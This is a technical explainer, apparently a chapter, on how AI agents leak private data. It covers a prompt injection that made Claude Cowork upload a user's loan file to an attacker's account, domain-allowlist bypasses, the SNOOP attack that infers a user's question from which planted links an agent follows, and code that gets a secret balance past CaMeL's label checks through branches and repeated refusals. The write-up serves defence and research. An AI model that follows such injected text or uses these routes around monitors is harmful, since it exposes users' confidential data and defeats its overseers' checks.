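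The same weakness affected Claude Cowork, an agent for office work that Anthropic released in January 2026. Two days after the release, PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* described a test in which a user gave Cowork access to a folder of property documents and uploaded a file that seemed to contain instructions for analysing them. Text hidden in that file got Cowork to send a loan estimate containing financial details and partial social security numbers to the attacker's Anthropic account. Cowork didn't ask for approval at any point.

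PromptArmor, a security firm, demonstrated this on Claude Haiku. Claude Opus 4.5, a larger model that generally resists injection better, also uploaded customer records in a separate test. Anthropic had described Cowork as a research preview with particular risks and told users to watch for suspicious actions. Willison objected that it was unfair to ask this of people who aren't programmers. Anthropic acknowledged the risk and began updating Cowork's virtual machine to restrict access to files, according to TechNadu's *Anthropic Claude Vulnerability Exposes Cowork AI to Data Exfiltration via Prompt Injection*.

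### Why a domain doesn't identify the recipient

In both attacks, the monitor correctly confirmed that the data was going to Anthropic. Millions of people can have accounts on the same domain, however, and the API key determines which of them receives the file. Willison has collected similar reports about other products:

| Product | What the rules allowed | How data could reach an attacker |
|---|---|---|
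| Superhuman, an email assistant | Images from a Google domain | Google Forms stores data from web addresses on that domain, and anyone can create a form |
| Google Antigravity, a coding tool | A site for testing web requests | Anyone can create a page there that records incoming requests |
| Salesforce Agentforce, a business agent | Images from an old Salesforce domain | The domain had expired, so researchers were able to register it |
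| Microsoft Copilot Cowork, an office agent | Emails to the user's own inbox | When the user opened an email, it loaded images from outside sites |

The attacks on Superhuman and Antigravity worked for much the same reason as the ones on Claude, since many people can receive data through the same domain. The Salesforce domain had a single owner, but the rule still allowed the domain after its owner changed. In the Copilot Cowork attack, the message went to the correct recipient, but the data leaked later, when the user's software displayed the message.

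A list of allowed domains still offers strong protection in some cases. If an agent needs to read only from a company's internal ledger, and no outsider can read anything there or see its records, the monitor can judge requests by domain alone. Willison thinks a web fetch tool could be safe if it were limited to domains that nobody can use to extract data, though he warns that such domains are hard to identify.

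For larger services, the monitor also has to check the account. Rehberger proposes that Claude's sandbox should connect only to the logged-in user's account. The sandbox could do this by replacing any API key in the agent's code with the user's own. A hijacked agent could then upload files only to that account, whatever code it ran. A filter that checks only the domain can't enforce this, because web requests, including the key, are normally encrypted. The request would have to pass through software that can decrypt it.

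For some domains on Claude's default list, the monitor would have to check who can read the page as well as which account the agent is using. GitHub, for example, lets users publish code and comments that anyone can read, so a hijacked agent could post a confidential file publicly from the user's own account.

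## Browsing choices that reveal the user's question

In the ZombieAgent attack, a hijacked agent spelled out a name by opening links in a certain order. An agent that has not been hijacked can also leak information through the links it opens. A research agent picks the pages that look most useful for its task, so the owner of a site that offers several distinct references can infer the task from which ones the agent opens.

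*Actions Speak Louder than Words*, by Ruichao Liang and colleagues, presents SNOOP, a system that automates this attack. The agent sends no private text and opens only references that fit the user's question, so a monitor that checks whether actions serve the task has no basis for blocking them.

The attacker needs a website that logs requests, and a link to it on a page the agent will visit. The link can appear in a plain line recommending further references. The attacker doesn't have to know the user's question or the topic of the page that carries the link. The attacker doesn't see the agent's visits to other sites.

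### From influenza to immune response

In the example that Liang and colleagues give, a user asks why influenza can be more severe or deadly than COVID-19 among children. The agent splits the question into subtasks on child mortality, severity, immune response and risk factors. While it works on immune response, it reads a medical page with the planted link and follows it to the attacker's site. Two choices follow:

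1. The site offers references on clinical outcomes and on biological mechanisms. The agent opens the one on mechanisms, and the server logs a request for "/ref/B".
2. The next page offers immune response and pathogenesis, the way a disease develops. The agent opens the one on immune response, and the server logs "/ref/B1".

The attacker now knows that the agent is researching immune response, but not that the question concerns influenza or children. The agent's choices during the other subtasks can reveal those details.

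The log₂ *N* limit caps two choices between two links at two bits, less than half the information in one letter of ZombieAgent's code. These choices reveal more about the user's question because the attacker wrote the references and decided which distinctions to test.

### Six signals in a server log

A server can record more than which page an agent opens. Liang and colleagues compared six signals in the influenza case, each time with four references, one of which matched the agent's current subtask.

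| Signal | How the attacker tells the four references apart | Agent gave a signal | Correct when it did | Requests | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Presence | Two rounds with one optional link each, which the agent opens or ignores | 95.8% | 89.6% | 2.0 | 12.6 |
| Choice | One link for each reference | 98.7% | 93.8% | 1.0 | 6.4 |
| Count | How often the agent asks for the next entry in a catalogue | 90.2% | 73.5% | 3.4 | 15.8 |
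| Order | The order in which the agent opens three shared pages | 94.1% | 67.9% | 3.0 | 14.2 |
| Timing | How long the agent waits before it continues | 87.3% | 58.6% | 1.6 | 26.5 |
| Size | How much of a file the agent downloads | 41.5% | 62.4% | 1.3 | 9.3 |

Choice was the most accurate signal and needed only one request. The other signals depend more on the agent's software and the network. A cache can hide repeated requests, parallel downloads can change their order, and a slow connection looks like a deliberate wait. The size signal fails whenever the agent downloads the whole file.

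Multiplying the two percentages gives the share of all trials in which the attacker got the right answer. That share is 92.6% for choice but only 25.9% for size, about the same as guessing among four references.

### Narrowing the topic step by step

The 93.8% accuracy is for four clearly different references. When Liang and colleagues offered 16, accuracy fell to 50%. When topics overlapped, accuracy fell from 62% to 13% as the number of references grew. SNOOP therefore offers a few broad topics at a time and builds the next page from the agent's choice. If the agent chooses stress, for example, the next page might offer work, family, money and studies as causes.

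SNOOP takes many of these topics from existing vocabularies, such as the US National Library of Medicine's list of medical terms, and a language model adds missing ones. If the agent doesn't respond to a page, SNOOP offers the page again. After further failures, it goes back to a broader topic, then switches to another of the user's subtasks. Finally, a model infers the user's probable question from the recorded choices.

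Errors accumulate as the attacker narrows the topic. In a controlled test with four levels of detail, the attacker recovered the target in 49% of cases by narrowing step by step, and in 14% by offering the most detailed topics at once. Four independent choices, each correct 93.8% of the time, would have recovered the target in about 77% of cases, so the finer choices must have been less reliable than the broad ones.

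### Recovering questions and profiles

For the main experiment, Liang and colleagues used 500 questions from StackExchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, and 378 turns of dialogue with 26 invented users. They ran two general-purpose agents, Codex and OpenHands, and two research agents, IterResearch and Open Deep Research. Each agent ran on GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.6 Flash.

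They scored the attack by comparing the concepts in SNOOP's reconstructed question with those in the real one. Precision is the share of SNOOP's concepts that are correct, and recall is the share of the real concepts that SNOOP found. F1 combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The score is 1 if the two sets of concepts match completely and 0 if they have nothing in common. A closely related broader or narrower concept gets half a point. In one worked example, SNOOP found four of five concepts exactly and "endocrine disease" in place of type 2 diabetes, so precision, recall and F1 are all 4.5 / 5 = 0.90.

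The table gives averages over the three models. A "usable trail" means that the agent made at least one choice the attacker could interpret.

| Agent | StackExchange: usable trail | StackExchange: concept F1 | StackExchange: correct intent | Dialogue: usable trail | Dialogue: profile F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 92% | 0.97 | 78% | 89% | 0.89 |
| OpenHands | 100% | 0.87 | 74% | 96% | 0.78 |
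| IterResearch | 97% | 0.85 | 69% | 76% | 0.78 |
| Open Deep Research | 88% | 0.86 | 60% | 73% | 0.73 |
| Average | 94% | 0.89 | 70% | 83% | 0.80 |

SNOOP needed about six pages of references per question. If each page offered four references, six choices could distinguish 4⁶ = 4,096 topics.

The concept scores leave out runs without a usable trail. Counting those runs as zero would lower the average from 0.89 to about 0.84 on StackExchange and from 0.79 to about 0.66 in the dialogues.

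The agents also met the planted link far more often than they would on the real web. Liang and colleagues saved a local copy of the pages the agents needed, used trial runs to find which pages the agents opened early, and planted the link on 2,600 of them, about three per task. The experiment therefore measures how much an attacker learns after getting a link onto the right page, and the 94% can't be used to estimate how often a real attacker would reach an agent.

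The agent's choices provided most of this information. In a separate test of Codex with GPT-5.5, which counted failed runs as zero, concept F1 on StackExchange was 0.81. It fell to 0.10 when the team replaced the agent's choices with random ones, and to 0.13 when the model had to guess from the general subject area. A model that was only good at inventing plausible questions would have scored higher in both controls.

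SNOOP identified the subject of a question more reliably than what the user wanted to know about it. It picked the correct intent from six categories, such as "explain", "compare" and "recommend", for 70% of StackExchange questions. But even the subject alone can be sensitive. One user asked how indefinite leave to remain differs from UK citizenship, and an attacker who learned only that the user was researching these two things could guess a lot about that person.

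To build the profiles, SNOOP combined evidence from several turns to infer facts such as where a user lives or works. Precision was 0.75, so about a quarter of the inferred facts were wrong. The attacker must also know which visits belong to the same user. In the published procedure, the attacker starts with choices already grouped by question, but a real server would receive requests from many people's agents. If those agents run in a provider's data centre, the requests may come from the same few network addresses.

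The user would probably not notice the attack. Each browsing choice may be sensible on its own, but the detour makes the answer slightly worse. With Codex and GPT-5.5, answers to StackExchange questions covered 93% of the concepts in the accepted answers without SNOOP and 87% with it, and typical answers became about 30% longer.

### Why four defences made little difference

Liang and colleagues repeated the experiment with four defences. In their summary, they report that every drop in F1 was below 0.03, but their detailed results include several drops of exactly 0.03.

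| Defence | Concept F1, StackExchange | Profile F1, dialogues | Usable trail, StackExchange |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.89 | 0.80 | 94% |
| Spotlighting | 0.86 | 0.77 | 89% |
| Firewalls | 0.88 | 0.77 | 87% |
| Task Shield | 0.88 | 0.77 | 88% |
| FIDES | 0.87 | 0.77 | 92% |

Spotlighting marks text from the web so that the model can distinguish it from the user's instructions. In this test, it replaced the spaces between words with a special character and added an instruction to treat such text as untrusted data. This helps against planted commands, but SNOOP's references contain useful descriptions, which a research agent is supposed to use.

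Firewalls has two filters. One removes suspected injections from incoming pages, and the other removes unnecessary private details from outgoing search terms and web addresses. The addresses on SNOOP's pages contain no private details to remove.

Task Shield (Jia, Qin and colleagues, 2024, *The Task Shield*) uses a language model to check whether each step contributes to the user's task. It extracts instructions from the user's messages, the agent's plans and tool results. The model scores each instruction from 0 to 1 for how much it contributes to each of the user's goals, and Task Shield flags the instruction if its scores add up to 0. On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, it cut the main attack's success rate from 47.69% to 2.07%.

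Liang and colleagues used a different version that checked only searches and page requests, not the text that came back, and required a score of at least 0.5. The higher threshold makes the check on actions stricter, but a request for a reference on immune response can still pass because it does contribute to a question about influenza. Checking the incoming text might have caught the planted link in some cases, but a suggestion to consult more references would probably pass that check too, since it fits almost any research task.

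The result for FIDES depends on how the tester labels the user's question. Costa and colleagues treat user messages as public by default, so under that default FIDES would not keep the question secret. Liang and colleagues labelled the question and other private context as confidential and had FIDES check the labels before each outgoing call.

This setting should have blocked much more than it did. Under the confidentiality rule that Costa and colleagues describe, a tool may send a value only to people who are allowed to read it. If the planner has read a confidential question, any search terms it writes are also confidential, so FIDES would block them from going to a public search engine and the agent could do hardly any research. But 92% of the StackExchange runs produced a usable trail, so the rule in the test must have been more lenient. Liang and colleagues don't specify which labels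 the rule allowed on outgoing data, which makes the result hard to interpret.

A rule lenient enough to allow ordinary research would probably miss SNOOP. The attacker supplied the web address of every reference, so the rule can treat each address as public even though the agent's choice of which one to open depends on the user's confidential question. Costa and colleagues state that FIDES restricts the data an agent sends directly, but that an observer may still learn something from the agent's decisions.

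None of the four defences limits which links an agent may follow, and such limits might work better. Anthropic's rule that Claude's web fetch tool can't follow links in fetched pages would stop an agent from using that tool to open the planted link. OpenAI's check against a public index would help less, because the attacker could again publish the pages in advance. With four references on each page, the attacker would need only 4 + 16 + 64 + 256 = 340 pages to cover four levels of choices for one broad subject.

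### Fetching pages the agent may not need

Liang and colleagues propose a defence that hides the choice, called selection-obfuscated retrieval (SOR). It works in three steps:

1. When the agent opens a page, software fetches the pages it links to, up to a fixed budget, whatever the user has asked. It stores them locally.
2. The agent reads and chooses among the local copies, so its choice causes no request that a website could record.
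3. If the agent needs a page that the software hasn't stored, the software requests it together with randomly chosen decoys, in random order.

In the influenza example, the software would fetch the references on clinical outcomes and biological mechanisms together. The attacker would see both requests but couldn't tell which reference the agent then read.

| | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
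| StackExchange concepts, no defence | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.89 |
| StackExchange concepts, SOR | 0.29 | 0.91 | 0.39 |
| Dialogue profiles, no defence | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.80 |
| Dialogue profiles, SOR | 0.27 | 0.99 | 0.39 |

Recall barely changed for the questions and rose for the profiles. The attacker's list still contains nearly all the right concepts, along with more than twice as many wrong ones. Someone who already knows a little about the user may be able to discard many of the wrong ones. For example, an employer who wants to know whether an employee is job hunting could ignore every concept unrelated to jobs.

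An attacker who knows about SOR could probably do better than SNOOP did. SOR picks its decoys independently of the user's interests, so if a user's agent returns several times, topics that keep appearing are more likely to be real. The attacker could also put more links on a page than the budget covers, so that the agent sometimes has to request the page it wants, though the decoys would still partly hide that request. Liang and colleagues report no test against an attacker who adapts like this. They designed the attack, the defence and the test environment themselves, so the drop to 0.39 is evidence that SOR works against the current version of SNOOP.

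SOR also makes the agent slower and more expensive. For StackExchange questions, the average number of pages fetched rose from 6.5 to 27.9, the tokens the model processed from 23,800 to 31,300, and the model's running time from 224 to 285 seconds. Liang and colleagues say SOR needs no additional model calls, but this applies only to the software that fetches the pages. They give no figures for answer quality with SOR on.

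Fetching pages the agent may never read has other drawbacks. The websites have to serve several times as many requests, and the agent contacts sites it would otherwise have avoided. Some links trigger an action when opened, such as cancelling a subscription, so the software would have to recognise and skip them.

SOR hides which pages an agent prefers but not its search terms. To study how much these terms reveal, Gurung, Gella and colleagues (2026), in *MosaicLeaks*, gave agents 1,001 research tasks, most of which required both a company's internal documents and the public web. A second model then tried to guess the company's secrets from the web searches alone.

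In one example, the agent twice searches the web for the growth in a supermarket's online traffic in 2020. It then finds the figure in an internal document and needs it for its next question, so it searches for the year when Instagram's content share was 15%. No single search reveals the secret, but someone who reads all three can infer that the supermarket's traffic grew by 15%.

Telling the agents to protect private information had inconsistent effects, but training worked better. When Gurung and colleagues trained a small Qwen model with a penalty for searches that revealed private information, the share of runs with a leak fell from 34.0% to 6.5%, and accuracy rose from 48.7% to 58.1%. The agent writes its own search terms, so it can learn to phrase them more carefully, but on SNOOP's pages the attacker writes the options and the agent can only pick one or leave.

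### What a network observer can infer

Earlier attacks required the attacker to watch the agent's network traffic, but not to plant a link. An internet provider, for example, can often see which domains an agent visits even though encryption hides the pages. *Network-Level Prompt and Trait Leakage in Local Research Agents* (Jeong, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2025) reports that research agents visit 70 to 140 domains for one request, which gives an observer many clues about what the user asked.

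Researchers gave a language model examples of requests with the resulting lists of domains, then had it guess new requests from their domains. A second model scored the guesses from 0 to 1 on only 20 requests. The average scores were 0.77 for the user's goal, 0.735 for the type of source, and 0.52 for the exact subject. An observer who followed simulated users over seven sessions could also infer up to 19 of 32 personal traits with high accuracy.

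Jeong and colleagues hid each request among five decoys, which lowered the score for inferring the user's goal from 0.77 to 0.565. Visiting fewer sites was nearly as effective and takes fewer resources than fetching decoy pages. When the agent visited only 10% of its usual domains, the score fell to 0.61 and the quality of its reports hardly changed. Visiting fewer sites would do less against SNOOP, which can extract a lot of information from a single site.

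Even without seeing the domains, an observer can often tell which agent someone is using from only the size and timing of encrypted data. Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025) showed this for traffic between users and online agents in *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis*. Searching the web, drawing a picture and running code each produce a different traffic pattern. A classifier used these patterns to identify which of 50 agents was in use, with an F1 of 0.866.

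An attacker can also use a person's choice of agents to guess their occupation. The attacker's top three guesses from 12 occupational groups included the correct one 73.9% of the time for simulated users and 69.1% of the time for 49 real participants. Three random guesses would include it 25% of the time.

*ANT* (2026) describes a test of 13 such methods on agents' network traffic. The methods often missed malicious tasks that resembled ordinary work, and they confused different kinds of task when their traffic patterns were similar.

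An attacker can make the traffic easier to interpret by influencing the agent in advance. *SkillWatermark* (Li, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) does this with a skill, a package of instructions that users install to make an agent better at a certain kind of work. In the paper's example, the skill contains instructions to answer briefly if the user seems elderly and to fetch medical images if the question is about health. Both instructions look helpful, and all the modified skills passed automated security checks. But an observer can tell from the amount of encrypted data whether the agent followed the instructions.

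This is closer to SNOOP because the attacker decides in advance what to find out, but the user has to install the skill and the attacker still has to watch the network. Li and colleagues leave it to future work to measure how accurately an observer could recover the information from start to finish.

Liang and colleagues ran versions of these attacks in their own test environment. The domain-based method had an F1 of 0.73 for the broad subject of StackExchange questions, but only 0.08 for groups of personal traits in the dialogues. The encrypted-traffic method picked the right category 43% and 16% of the time, respectively. SNOOP's scores of 0.89 and 0.80 are for more detailed information, so they aren't directly comparable. Liang's team also had to adapt the older attacks to this setting, which may have weakened them.

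Websites can also learn about users without planting links or watching the network. In *SPILLage*, Roh, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026) had agents shop on Amazon and eBay for simulated users whose emails and chats contained irrelevant private facts. One user needed glucose test strips and had mentioned a divorce. An agent can reveal the divorce by typing it into the search box or by clicking on a product for divorce parties. Across 1,080 runs with older OpenAI models, agents revealed irrelevant facts through clicks and scrolling about five times as often as through text.

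A monitor that inspects only typed text would miss most of these disclosures. Roh and colleagues' simpler remedy was to remove the irrelevant facts before the agents started, which also improved their success at the shopping tasks by up to 17.9%. Removing facts can't hide the request itself, though, because an agent has to be told that the user wants glucose test strips before it can shop for them.

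## Secrets that escape through branches and refusals

An agent sometimes needs a secret to do its job. A bank agent, for example, may have to check the customer's balance before making a payment. CaMeL, FIDES and Randori let an agent use such data but label it so that software can keep it from outsiders. This works well when a program copies a secret or calculates with it, but protecting the secret is harder when the program only uses it to decide what to do next. Garby and colleagues, who built Randori in their language LLMbda, describe two ways to get a secret past CaMeL's labels.

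### A variable that stays the same

In one example, an attacker wants to know whether a customer's balance is above €50,000. A simple program could reveal this by emailing the attacker if it is. CaMeL blocks the email, even if its text is harmless, because it labels the current position in the program as well as each value. Positions inside a branch whose condition depends on the balance are labelled secret, and CaMeL does not allow emails to outsiders from there.

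The attacker can avoid the refusal with two extra variables:

```
1  tmp = True
2  rich = True
3  if balance > 50000: tmp = False
4  if tmp: rich = False
5  if rich: send_email(stranger, "rich")
```

| Line | Balance of €80,000 | Balance of €20,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | Both variables are true and public | Both variables are true and public |
| 3 | The program sets `tmp` to false, and CaMeL marks it as secret | The program skips the assignment, so `tmp` stays true and public |
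| 4 | The program skips the assignment, so `rich` stays true and public | The program sets `rich` to false, and it stays public |
| 5 | The condition is public, so CaMeL sends the email | The condition is false, so the program sends nothing |

In both runs, `rich` ends up labeled public, even though it is true only if the balance is above €50,000. CaMeL changes a variable's label only when it executes an assignment. With a balance of €80,000, the program skips the assignment that would have marked `rich` as secret.

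Each comparison gives the attacker one bit, but the program can repeat it with a new threshold. Since `rich` is public, the program can use it to choose that threshold, halving the range of possible balances each time. Twenty rounds distinguish 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 values, enough to find any balance below about a million euros to the nearest euro.

An attacker would first have to get such a program into the plan, which is difficult because CaMeL's planner doesn't read untrusted data. But Peters-Gill and colleagues showed that an attacker's text can reach a planner when one agent passes a message to another. The label checks are then the only protection left, so a gap in them matters most in this case.

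### Fenton, Denning and the branch not taken

The problem is much older than language models. Garby and colleagues credit the example to Fenton, who described it in 1974. Denning rewrote it as conventional program code in *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* in 1976. Her paper is mainly about the lattice, an ordering of security levels that determines how labels combine, and FIDES and LLMbda still use one. *First-order Gradual Information Flow Types with Gradual Guarantees*, from 2020, uses almost the same pair of branches to compare monitors.

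One remedy is to check the program before it runs. Denning and Denning, in *Certification of Programs for Secure Information Flow*, proposed adding such a check to ordinary compilers. A compiler can examine both branches and find that `rich` depends on the balance whichever branch the program later takes. This could work for an agent that writes its whole plan in advance, and Garby and colleagues suggest it for future work. The check is harder when an agent generates more code during the run.

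A monitor can also deal with the problem while the program runs. *An Empirical Study of Information Flows in Real-World JavaScript* (2019) describes a rule called "no sensitive upgrade", under which the monitor stops a program that tries to change a variable's label inside a branch that depends on a secret. With a balance of €80,000, it would stop the program at line 3, before `tmp` became secret. With €20,000, the program would run to the end. The attacker would get no email in either case. But the monitor also stops harmless programs that do this, unless the programmer marks the variable as secret before the branch.

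These rules are easy to get wrong. *Generalizing Permissive-Upgrade in Dynamic Information Flow Analysis* (2015) extends a less strict version of the rule to systems with many security levels and includes a program that still leaks a secret if the monitor assigns a slightly different label at one step.

Garby and colleagues also found a simpler fault in CaMeL's interpreter, which treats the result as trusted when an untrusted value is inserted into a string literal. This seems more likely to come up by accident than the program with `tmp` and `rich`, because an ordinary plan might build the text of an email this way.

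### Refusals as answers

Stopping the program prevents one leak but can cause another, because whether the program is stopped can depend on the secret. Suppose the program tries to email a stranger only if the balance is above €50,000. The monitor correctly refuses to send the email, but anyone who can tell that it refused learns that the balance is above €50,000.

One such bit is usually tolerable. The trouble with CaMeL, according to Garby and colleagues, is that its interpreter sits inside an ordinary Python loop that does not track labels. If a program fails, the loop asks the planner for a new one, and the new attempt starts without any labels from the old one. An attacker who controls the planner could use this to find the balance:

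1. The first program triggers a refusal if the balance is above €524,288. Otherwise it causes an ordinary error, such as a division by zero, so that the loop continues in either case.
2. The planner learns which kind of failure occurred and chooses the next threshold, in the upper or the lower half of the range.
3. After enough attempts, the planner writes the balance into a new program as a plain number. The number has no label, so the program can email it to anyone.

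With *k* attempts, the planner can distinguish up to 2ᵏ balances. Even if limited to ten attempts, it could learn a balance below about €1 million to within roughly €1,000.

CaMeL censors error messages before the planner reads them, but this doesn't help if the planner can still distinguish a refusal from other failures. An honest planner wouldn't search for the balance like this, but it might still leak a little information. For instance, if it drops a step after a refusal, its later actions depend on the secret.

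Moving the loop inside the label tracking would stop the leak. But the error from a failed attempt would then carry the labels of the data that caused it, and so would every program the planner wrote after reading that error. If an untrusted file caused the error, all later attempts would be untrusted too, and the bank's rules would block their payments.

### What FIDES leaves untracked

FIDES permits some leaks through branches on purpose. Costa and colleagues prove that it satisfies a property called explicit secrecy, which covers the data an agent sends but not its choice of which calls to make. Take one particular sequence of tool calls and write *g* for its combined effect on stored data. If *d*₁ and *d*₂ are two sets of data with the same public parts, the property requires that

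*g*(*d*₁) and *g*(*d*₂) also have the same public parts.

The definition uses the same sequence on both sides, so it ignores anything an observer could learn from the agent choosing a different sequence. Suppose the agent has two public notices stored in variables. After reading the balance, it posts one notice if the balance is high and the other if it is low. Both texts are public, so a rule that checks only the label of the posted text allows either. Anyone who knows how the agent chooses can tell from the notice whether the balance is high or low.

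Costa and colleagues argue that preventing these leaks would restrict agents too much. Once an agent had read anything secret, it could hardly call any tool with a publicly visible effect, even for an unrelated task. They point out that web browsers and TaintDroid, a system that tracks private data in Android apps, make the same compromise.

How much an agent leaks depends on how easily it can make many choices. If the model picks each tool call separately, revealing a long secret takes many steps. In a program, a short loop can copy the whole secret by checking each bit and adding a matching 1 or 0 to a public string. Garby and colleagues therefore consider explicit secrecy weakest for agents that write and run code.

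Refusals also give a FIDES planner information. In Costa and colleagues' formal description, the agent aborts when a call breaks a rule. In their tests, FIDES instead reports the refusal to the planner and lets it continue, which improves utility. Explicit secrecy doesn't cover what an observer could infer from the planner's next calls.

FIDES can accept answers from a small fixed set, and this option can also declassify secrets. For example, a rule could release the answer to "is the balance above €50,000?" but withhold the balance.

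Such answers can reveal more together than any one does alone, but the labels don't record how many have been given. When FIDES combines two labels, it takes the broader of the two answer types, so twenty yes-or-no answers together still have the type "yes or no", although they can reveal the whole balance. A developer who used this option for secrets would need a separate limit on the number of questions. Costa and colleagues didn't use the option in their evaluation, so their results don't show how much it would leak or how many more tasks it would allow.

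Garby and colleagues accept that both choices are defensible. They object that an auditor examining a run can't tell whether a value got through because the developer meant to release it or because someone exploited the exception.

### Constructed examples and live products

Most of the evidence for these leaks comes from reading code and definitions. Garby and colleagues constructed the balance program to show the gap in CaMeL's labels. They also describe the retry leak, but report no experiment that uses it to extract a secret. FIDES's exceptions are in its published design. None of this work reports using an untaken branch, a series of refusals or FIDES's exceptions to attack a deployed agent.

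The closest demonstration on a live product is Radware's ZombieAgent, where a private name determined the order in which ChatGPT opened web addresses. Explicit secrecy doesn't cover this kind of flow. But Radware was testing OpenAI's rule about web addresses, not a system that tracks labels, so the attack doesn't show how often someone could do the same to FIDES.

Benchmarks are also a poor way to look for these leaks. The attacks in AgentDojo try to make an agent do something, such as send money. A benchmark would reveal a program that leaks the balance by skipping an assignment only if someone had written a test for it, whereas a proof can cover programs that nobody has thought of.

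### Noninterference

The property to prove is called noninterference, which *Nonmalleable Progress Leakage* (2025) credits to Goguen and Meseguer (1982). The test is to run a program twice, changing only the secrets. The program fails if someone who sees only the public results could notice any difference. The balance program fails because the stranger receives an email in one run and not in the other.

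The same idea works for trust. One would change only the untrusted data, such as the contents of an email, and check that everything the program treats as trusted stays the same. If it does, an attacker who writes the email can't influence any trusted value.

Most practical systems guarantee a weaker version, called termination-insensitive noninterference, which allows a secret to affect whether the program finishes. As *Reconciling Shannon and Scott with a Lattice of Computable Information* (2022) explains, this permits loops whose length depends on a secret, which many useful programs need. But it also accepts a program that finishes only if a secret number is zero or less, so an observer can learn something about the number from whether the program finishes.

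### The theorem for LLMbda

Garby and colleagues prove a guarantee of this kind for every program in LLMbda, including programs that ask a model for code and then run it. They checked the proof by computer in Lean, a language for formal mathematics. The interpreter that runs the agents is also written in Lean, and they prove that it matches the definitions used in the theorem. CaMeL has no comparable proof.

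A language model may answer the same prompt differently each time, so comparing two single runs would prove little. The theorem instead compares the probabilities of all possible public results. Suppose an agent posts either notice A or notice B:

| Result | Low balance | High balance, allowed | High balance, forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice A | 60% | 30% | 40% |
| Notice B | 40% | 40% | 60% |
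| The program never finishes | 0% | 30% | 0% |

Write *μ* and *ν* for the probabilities of the finished results with a low and a high balance. The theorem requires a third set of probabilities, *ω*, such that

*μ* ≤ *ω* and *ν* ≤ *ω* for every result, and the total of *ω* is at most 1.

In the allowed case, *ω* can be 60% for A and 40% for B. The high balance only makes some runs stop that would otherwise have posted A. In the forbidden case, *ω* would have to be at least 60% for each notice, for a total of at least 120%, which is impossible. If the program always finishes, the condition requires the two sets of probabilities to be identical.

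Garby and colleagues first tried a simpler definition that compared only the runs that finish. In the allowed case, notice A appears in 30/70, or about 43%, of finished runs when the balance is high and 60% when it is low. The simpler definition would therefore reject a program whose only fault is that it sometimes stops.

They also derive a limit on how far the finished results can differ:

½ Σ |*μ* − *ν*| ≤ (*s*₁ + *s*₂) / 2

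where *s*₁ and *s*₂ are the probabilities that the program never finishes with a low and a high balance. Both sides are 15% in the allowed case. An observer who can also tell that a run has stopped learns more than this, because the formula counts only finished results.

The proof uses an imaginary version of the interpreter that skips a computation as soon as it becomes secret and returns a dummy value. This version never uses the secret, so it produces the same probabilities for a high and a low balance. It is also at least as likely as the real interpreter to finish with any given public result, so its probabilities can serve as *ω* for both balances.

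LLMbda applies a version of "no sensitive upgrade" to the agent's conversation with the model. It stops a program that tries to add a message to a public conversation from inside a secret branch. Stopping the program reveals one bit, which the theorem allows because "never finishes" includes runs that the monitor stops.

In a real agent, a stop could reveal much more than one bit. A program could email a stranger the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on, and trigger a refusal when it reached the balance in thousands of euros. The last number the stranger received would reveal the balance. The theorem doesn't address this because it compares only final results, and LLMbda's tools are functions inside the program. Garby and colleagues acknowledge that a better model would include interaction with outside tools. Their benchmark version of Randori avoids the problem by copying changes to the simulated bank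 only after the program returns a result. But a real email can't wait until the end if a later step depends on the reply.

### What endorsement does to the guarantee

By design, endorsement breaks the part of the guarantee that concerns trust. The two successful attacks on Randori relied on endorsement, so they don't contradict the theorem.

Garby and colleagues prove that the secrecy guarantee still holds, whatever an attacker writes in the untrusted data and whatever the program endorses. An attacker therefore can't use an endorsement to get the balance into a public result, except through the stops that the theorem already allows. The same proof would cover declassification if the roles of secrecy and trust were reversed, so a program could release a secret without weakening the guarantee about trust.

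These protections depend on developers labeling secrets correctly and on each tool checking the labels of its arguments before it acts. If a developer forgets to mark the balance as secret, it counts as public and the theorem does not protect it.

### Practice on data without secrets

Randori's practice runs avoid the retry leak because errors on the mock bank account can't depend on the customer's real balance. The planner can therefore retry as often as the developer allows without receiving any secret information.

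Once a program works, or the planner runs out of attempts, Randori prompts the planner for the final version in the same conversation. The prompt includes a warning that names such as "Monthly rent" came from the mock account and probably won't match those in the real one, so the final program should have the quarantined model find the right transaction from a description. A refusal on the real account can still reveal one bit of information, but the planner gets no second attempt that could reveal another.

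Running the program only once also keeps the agent from repeating an action by accident. If an ordinary agent makes a payment, fails at a later step and starts again, it may pay twice.

But practice doesn't reveal every mistake. A placeholder file won't show the planner that a real bill has an unusual layout. The mock account also doesn't raise label errors, so a program that breaks a rule may pass every practice run and fail on the real account. Garby and colleagues suggest simulating the label checks during practice. They rule out letting a program catch real label errors and continue, because it could then use refusals to probe a secret repeatedly.

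A user could also undo some of this protection. Users often repeat a failed request, and may add that the last attempt was refused. This gives the new planner information that Randori had kept from it. One or two repeats would reveal little, but an automated service that resubmits failed requests with their error messages would recreate the loop that Garby and colleagues found around CaMeL.

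## What a monitor of actions can enforce in principle

Most of the defences so far check an agent's next action against a rule, taking its earlier actions into account, then allow or stop it. *Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) works out which rules such a monitor can enforce. The result explains why a monitor can enforce a payment cap exactly but can only approximate a rule that a secret must stay secret.

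### Rules with a definite point of violation

Schneider considers a monitor that observes each step of one run and can stop the program before the next. It doesn't know what the program will do later, or what it would have done with other data. Such a monitor has to judge each run on its own, and it has to reject a bad run after a finite number of steps. Write *σ* for a run and *σ*[..*i*] for its first *i* steps. A rule is called a safety property if

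for every forbidden run *σ*, there is a step *i* such that every run beginning with *σ*[..*i*] is also forbidden.

A violation of a safety property happens at a definite point, and nothing the program does afterwards can undo it. Schneider proves that a monitor of this kind can't enforce any rule that isn't a safety property.

"Never pay more than $100 in total" is a safety property. If an agent has paid $60 and $30, a further payment of $20 would break the rule, and the monitor needs only the running total to detect this. "No email after reading payroll" is another, and closely resembles Schneider's own example. The monitor only has to remember whether the agent has read the payroll file:

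| Has the agent read payroll? | It tries to read payroll | It tries to send an email |
|---|---|---|
| No | Allow, and change the answer to yes | Allow |
| Yes | Allow | Refuse |

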